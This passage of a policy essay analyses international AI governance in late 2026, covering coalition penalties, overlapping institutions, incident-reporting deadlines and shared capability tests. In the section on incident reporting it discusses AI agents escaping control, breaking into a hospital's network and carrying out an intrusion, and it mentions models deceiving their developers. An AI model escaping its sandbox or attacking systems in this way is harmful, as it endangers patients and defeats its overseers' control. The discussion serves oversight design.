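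Access to frontier models is a weaker inducement, since a country that loses Claude can download Kimi, and the June suspension gave even allies reason to doubt any promise to supply them. Withholding models can also make everyone less safe. A hospital that can't use the best tools to find its own security flaws is easier to break into, and attackers can then use its computers against targets in member states. Bernauer and colleagues mention Barrett's idea of reserving the results of a treaty's joint research for its parties. An AI treaty might reasonably do this with research on new medicines, but its members would be foolish to withhold a method for containing dangerous agents from a Chinese developer that would use it.

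Restricting market access could put pressure on China through its exporters. Unlike a ban on goods made with uncertified AI, Nordhaus's uniform tariff would not require customs officers to work out which AI a factory had used. A tariff of 2 per cent on the EU's imports from China would come to more than €10 billion a year at present trade levels. But a government that sees AI as decisive for its security might well pay that much, and European customers would bear some of the cost.

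The greater danger is that the outsiders form a bloc of their own. In the ten-state model, where each member imposes a penalty of 0.4 on each outsider, four members were enough to attract a fifth. If every outsider also imposes a penalty of 0.4 on every member, a state that joins escapes the members' penalties but incurs new ones from the remaining outsiders. With four members, it would escape a penalty of 1.6, take on one of 2 from the five states still outside, and lose the usual net 1.5 by complying, so it would stay out. Seven states would have to be members before an eighth found it worthwhile to join, so retaliation nearly doubles the size of the group that has to form first.

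Penalties are therefore more likely to split the world if a small coalition uses them early. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also sanction reluctant states, but it begins with both leading powers as members. A coalition of democracies would have to penalise China from the start, and China already has the beginnings of a bloc in WAICO and can offer its partners cheap models.

A penalty also has to target poor safety practices. The State Department's demand that Pax Silica's members choose between blocs takes no account of their safety records. A rule that rewarded countries for inspecting data centres and reporting incidents would give a WAICO signatory such as Kenya a reason to do both, and would let China qualify without abandoning its own organisation.

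## What overlapping agreements cover and leave out

Kenya has signed both WAICO's founding agreement and the Call for Control, and it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. No single body oversees all three. Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions like this a regime complex, and they disagree about whether it is a good way to govern.

In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith used a new dataset to map the international institutions that dealt with AI between 2015 and 2024. The map covers their scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, or roughly how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how far they overlap, and whether any has authority over the others. Geith found a variety of young, partly overlapping arrangements and no central regulator. Governments have since added WAICO, the UN's panel and dialogue, and the planned channel between Washington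 and Beijing, but there is still no central regulator at the end of 2026.

### One body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare a single AI body with many. A single body can have more power. The World Trade Organization, for example, has enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of clashing with it. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Its parties did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. One set of meetings is also cheaper to attend than several, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups.

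But a single body takes a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent, though it also covered harder subjects, such as services and patents, so the extra parties don't explain all of the delay. A single body can also fail completely, or survive in a useless form and block something better. Many bodies can try different approaches and copy what works, and they collapse as a group only if all of them fail at once.

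This last advantage is limited for AI, because a second institution is a useful backup only if it does the same job for the same members. If the US-China incident channel failed, neither WAICO nor the network of safety institutes could replace it, because the United States is not a member of WAICO and China is not a member of the network. A single hostile administration in Washington could also weaken the channel, the network and the Council of Europe's convention at the same time.

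Having many bodies also lets governments choose the one that suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues think it "may help or hinder", and give examples of both. Rich countries moved the rules on patents and copyright from one organisation to another until they reached the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN forum and got a treaty banning the mines. The United States has led most of the successful moves, so forum shopping tends to favour states that are already powerful.

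The danger in AI is that a government under pressure to accept compulsory testing can join a body that requires less and say it is cooperating. Companies can do something similar. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI firms sent people to an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but seemed to give UN forums less priority.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue for strengthening existing institutions because rivalry between states makes a new central body unrealistic. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* goes further and argues that a network of networks would work better than a centralised system. Roberts and colleagues have the more convincing case, because the American government rejects global governance outright, which rules out a single regulator whatever its merits.

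Cihon and colleagues suggested watching whether the separate bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps on their own. In 2020 they gave two examples of problems that international law did not clearly cover. The first was cyberwarfare using AI, where the incident channel might eventually help with accidents that look like cyberattacks. The second was machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and no agreement yet limits their development.

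### Counting states, developers and computers

In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General counted how many UN members were party to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven states had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, give the full distribution:

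| Initiatives joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The choice of initiatives exaggerated the gap. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could join all seven, and all of them did. The count also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions that states had adopted without a vote. If it had included them, hardly any state would have scored zero. Countries also got no credit for initiatives they had joined only through the EU or the African Union. The figures are also out of date, since 91 countries and organisations have now endorsed the Delhi declaration and 38 states have signed WAICO's agreement.

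The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), by a team under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers 40 countries up to early 2025. Only six had taken part in all five government initiatives it examined: the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China and India had each taken part in two, and Brazil in one. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Zeng co-led, describes the six as having signed all five key declarations and initiatives on AI safety. But two of the five were about military AI, and another was the first meeting of the network of safety institutes, which countries attended rather than signed. The index also gives Finland and Norway zero out of five. They launched the Call for Control nineteen months later.

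Neither count measures how many frontier developers the initiatives cover. All 11 are based in the United States, China or France, and each of those states had already joined at least one of the UN report's initiatives. If all 118 absent states had also joined one, the number of participating states would have risen from 75 to 193, but the initiatives would have covered no additional frontier developers.

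WAICO's size also depends heavily on the measure used. Its 38 signatories make up about 20 per cent of the UN's members and are home to four of the 11 developers, or 36 per cent. Anthropic cites a forecast in which the United States has 11 times as much computing power as China. In that case, WAICO would have, through China, about 8 per cent of the two countries' total. The gap is even wider for Africa, which has 54 of the UN's 193 members but, according to the World Internet Conference, less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Economic output is another measure, and Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) finds that regional forums with their own practical approaches to AI represent 62 per cent of the world economy.

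The right measure of coverage depends on what an agreement is for. A limit on training needs to cover computing power, while a rule about sealing test environments needs to cover developers. Counting states makes sense for a warning system, because any country can be the victim. The World Internet Conference makes a broader case for counting states, based on the "barrel effect". Just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, a gap in one country's rules could put everyone at risk. This argument is persuasive for open-weight models, which people can run almost anywhere, but much less so for training a frontier model, which very few countries could host unnoticed.

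### Seven governments and seven agreements

The table compares seven governments' positions on the main agreements in December 2026. The row for the safety institutes counts the network's founders and Kenya.

| | United States | China | EU | Britain | India | Brazil | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | No | Ratified | Signed | No | No | No |
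| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| WAICO, 2026 | No | Approved | No | No | No | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control, 2026 | No | No | Yes (Commission) | No | No | Not confirmed | Yes |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | No | No | No | No | No |

The seven governments form 21 pairs, 16 of which share at least one text about safety. The Bletchley Declaration covers 15 of these pairs, and the Call for Control adds one more, the EU and Kazakhstan. This count excludes Pax Silica and WAICO because neither obliges its members to test a model or report an accident.

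Much of this overlap comes from the Bletchley Declaration, whose promises are very general. Without the declaration, only five pairs remain. Three of these link the United States, the EU and Britain through the convention and the network. The EU and Kazakhstan share the Call, and the United States and China share the planned channel. If Brazil has signed the Call, the total is seven. None of the 21 pairs has a binding AI safety treaty in force.

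Among the rivals, the United States and China share the most agreements. Both endorsed the Bletchley and Delhi declarations, and they are the only two governments due to use the incident channel. China and India, which fought a deadly border clash in 2020, share only the two declarations. If an Indian company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, neither government would have an agreed AI contact to call. China's only specific link with Brazil or Kazakhstan is WAICO, and China has no specific link with Britain or the EU.

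The UN adds a little common ground between every pair of rivals. Natorski records that in 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI, and that the Assembly adopted both without a vote. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one was about helping countries build their AI skills. Each rival could accept the other's resolution, perhaps because neither was binding. States have been more divided over weapons. In December 2024, a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against it and China and India among the 15 abstentions.

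### Kazakhstan's three memberships

Kazakhstan, which has no developers near the frontier, appears three times in the table, as often as China, which has four. *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and that this alarmed Washington. Kazakhstan matters to the American coalition as a potential source of critical minerals. In September 2026 it also signed the Call for Control. The three agreements offer it American chips, Chinese training and perhaps one day an international institution to turn to.

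Suppose a company in Almaty runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, and an agent built on the model breaks into a hospital's network in Astana. Pax Silica may have helped supply the chips, and WAICO may have trained the engineers, but neither entitles Kazakhstan to information from the model's developer or technical help in stopping the agent. The Call asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, but nobody has set up a system for this. If the agent also attacked an American hospital, Washington could eventually use its channel to Beijing, but Kazakhstan would have to ask Washington or Beijing for information.

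Kazakhstan can keep its promises under all three texts at once, so they do not conflict legally, but they could conflict in practice. Pax Silica's members say they will work together to protect sensitive technologies, while WAICO supports joint research. If Kazakhstan let Chinese researchers use a data centre full of restricted American chips for a WAICO project, Washington could reasonably object. Kazakhstan could avoid this by keeping the project on other computers, without leaving either organisation.

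Washington's demand that partners choose sides goes well beyond this problem. Leaving WAICO would not reduce Kazakhstan's protection against AI accidents, because WAICO doesn't yet provide any, but it would deprive the United States of a possible go-between. Losing that go-between might be justified if Kazakhstan were leaking technology, but there is no public evidence that it is.

### One accident, three reports

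A company can face several overlapping rules even where governments have no agreement with each other. In a hypothetical case, a large Californian developer sells its most powerful model in New York and Europe. On Monday 1 March 2027, it learns that an agent has escaped its control and shut down a German hospital's computers, causing a patient's death.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
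|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

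If the damage to the hospital is bad enough, the first report to the EU is due on Wednesday. New York's is due on Thursday, and California's is due on Tuesday 16 March, or sooner if more people are in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the code of practice sets deadlines in days for the companies that have signed it.

Reporting to three recipients is better than reporting to one if an official in Brussels notices something that an official in Sacramento misses. But the company also has to complete three forms, using three definitions of an incident, when its engineers should be trying to stop the agent. California's law lets the state accept a report made under federal rules that are at least as strict, which would remove one of the forms, but Congress has not passed such rules. The simplest improvement would be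 a common form that the company sends to all three recipients by the earliest deadline.

The definitions leave a more serious gap. Under California's law, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that show a much higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody in July, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report to California. The EU might have been entitled to a report because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a small part in the attack.

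None of the three rules requires anyone to tell China, Australia or Kazakhstan. California's officials may pass reports on to the federal government, which could then use the channel to China. If a developer took eight days to notice an intrusion, as OpenAI did, and then took the full 15 days allowed to report it, the federal government might first hear from California 23 days after the attack began.

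### Technical standards and common tests

Engineers have a long record of cooperating across political divides. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards for products ranging from screw threads to medical equipment. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, and the American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to it. Each country's body has one vote, and a draft standard generally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Neither the United States nor China can therefore block a standard alone, unlike in the UN Security Council, where each can veto a resolution.

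The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A company can follow it by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. The standard does not specify how to measure whether a model can break into a network, so two companies could both be certified even if one had a far more dangerous model.

Laws can give voluntary technical standards legal effect by referring to them. WTO rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, with exceptions for aims such as national security. But these rules apply to goods, so they might cover a robot but probably don't cover a chatbot sold as an online service.

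Other work focuses on connecting existing standards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), describes a shared database of AI standards from five organisations, including the ITU, ISO and the IEC. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* argues that separate rules can form a coherent system without being identical if they connect well. One of its examples is a G7 scheme in which developers report how they manage risks. These reports can also connect to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

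A common test could connect rival governments in the same way. Suppose that the United States, China and the EU all used the same 100 tasks to measure how well a model can break into networks. The EU might require extra safeguards at 40 successes, the United States at 50 and China at 60. A model that scored 55 would then need extra safeguards in the EU and the United States but not in China. The governments would still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they would agree on what the model could do. They could then negotiate over the threshold, which is easier than negotiating over whether a model is "dangerous".

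ISO may be too slow to write such a test. Its standards commonly take about three years, and if training efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given result will fall about 216-fold in that time. Safety institutes can work faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that the institutes of the countries behind the Seoul Declaration should agree on harmonised standards, which other countries might then copy. ITU's report notes that the American and British institutes promised in April 2024 to run joint exercises and share test data, and that Singapore and Canada later made agreements with Britain. But China is outside this group, and Beijing might see a standard it had no part in writing as another Western condition.

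There are potential partners in China for cooperation on AI safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, as giving more prominence to experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and want common international standards. It also lists obstacles to cooperation with the United States, including hawkish attitudes in both countries and uncertainty about the future of the American institute.

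Secrecy is another difficulty. A good test keeps its questions hidden from developers, and each government would suspect the other of passing them to its own companies. A bioweapons test would be worse, because a rival could learn something from the questions themselves. The institutes could partly avoid this by agreeing on the method and level of difficulty and letting each country write its own questions. They would then have to check that the two versions were equally hard, perhaps by running both on an open-weight model that either side can download. A test of whether an agent stays inside its sandbox would be a sensible start, since sharing it would reveal little.
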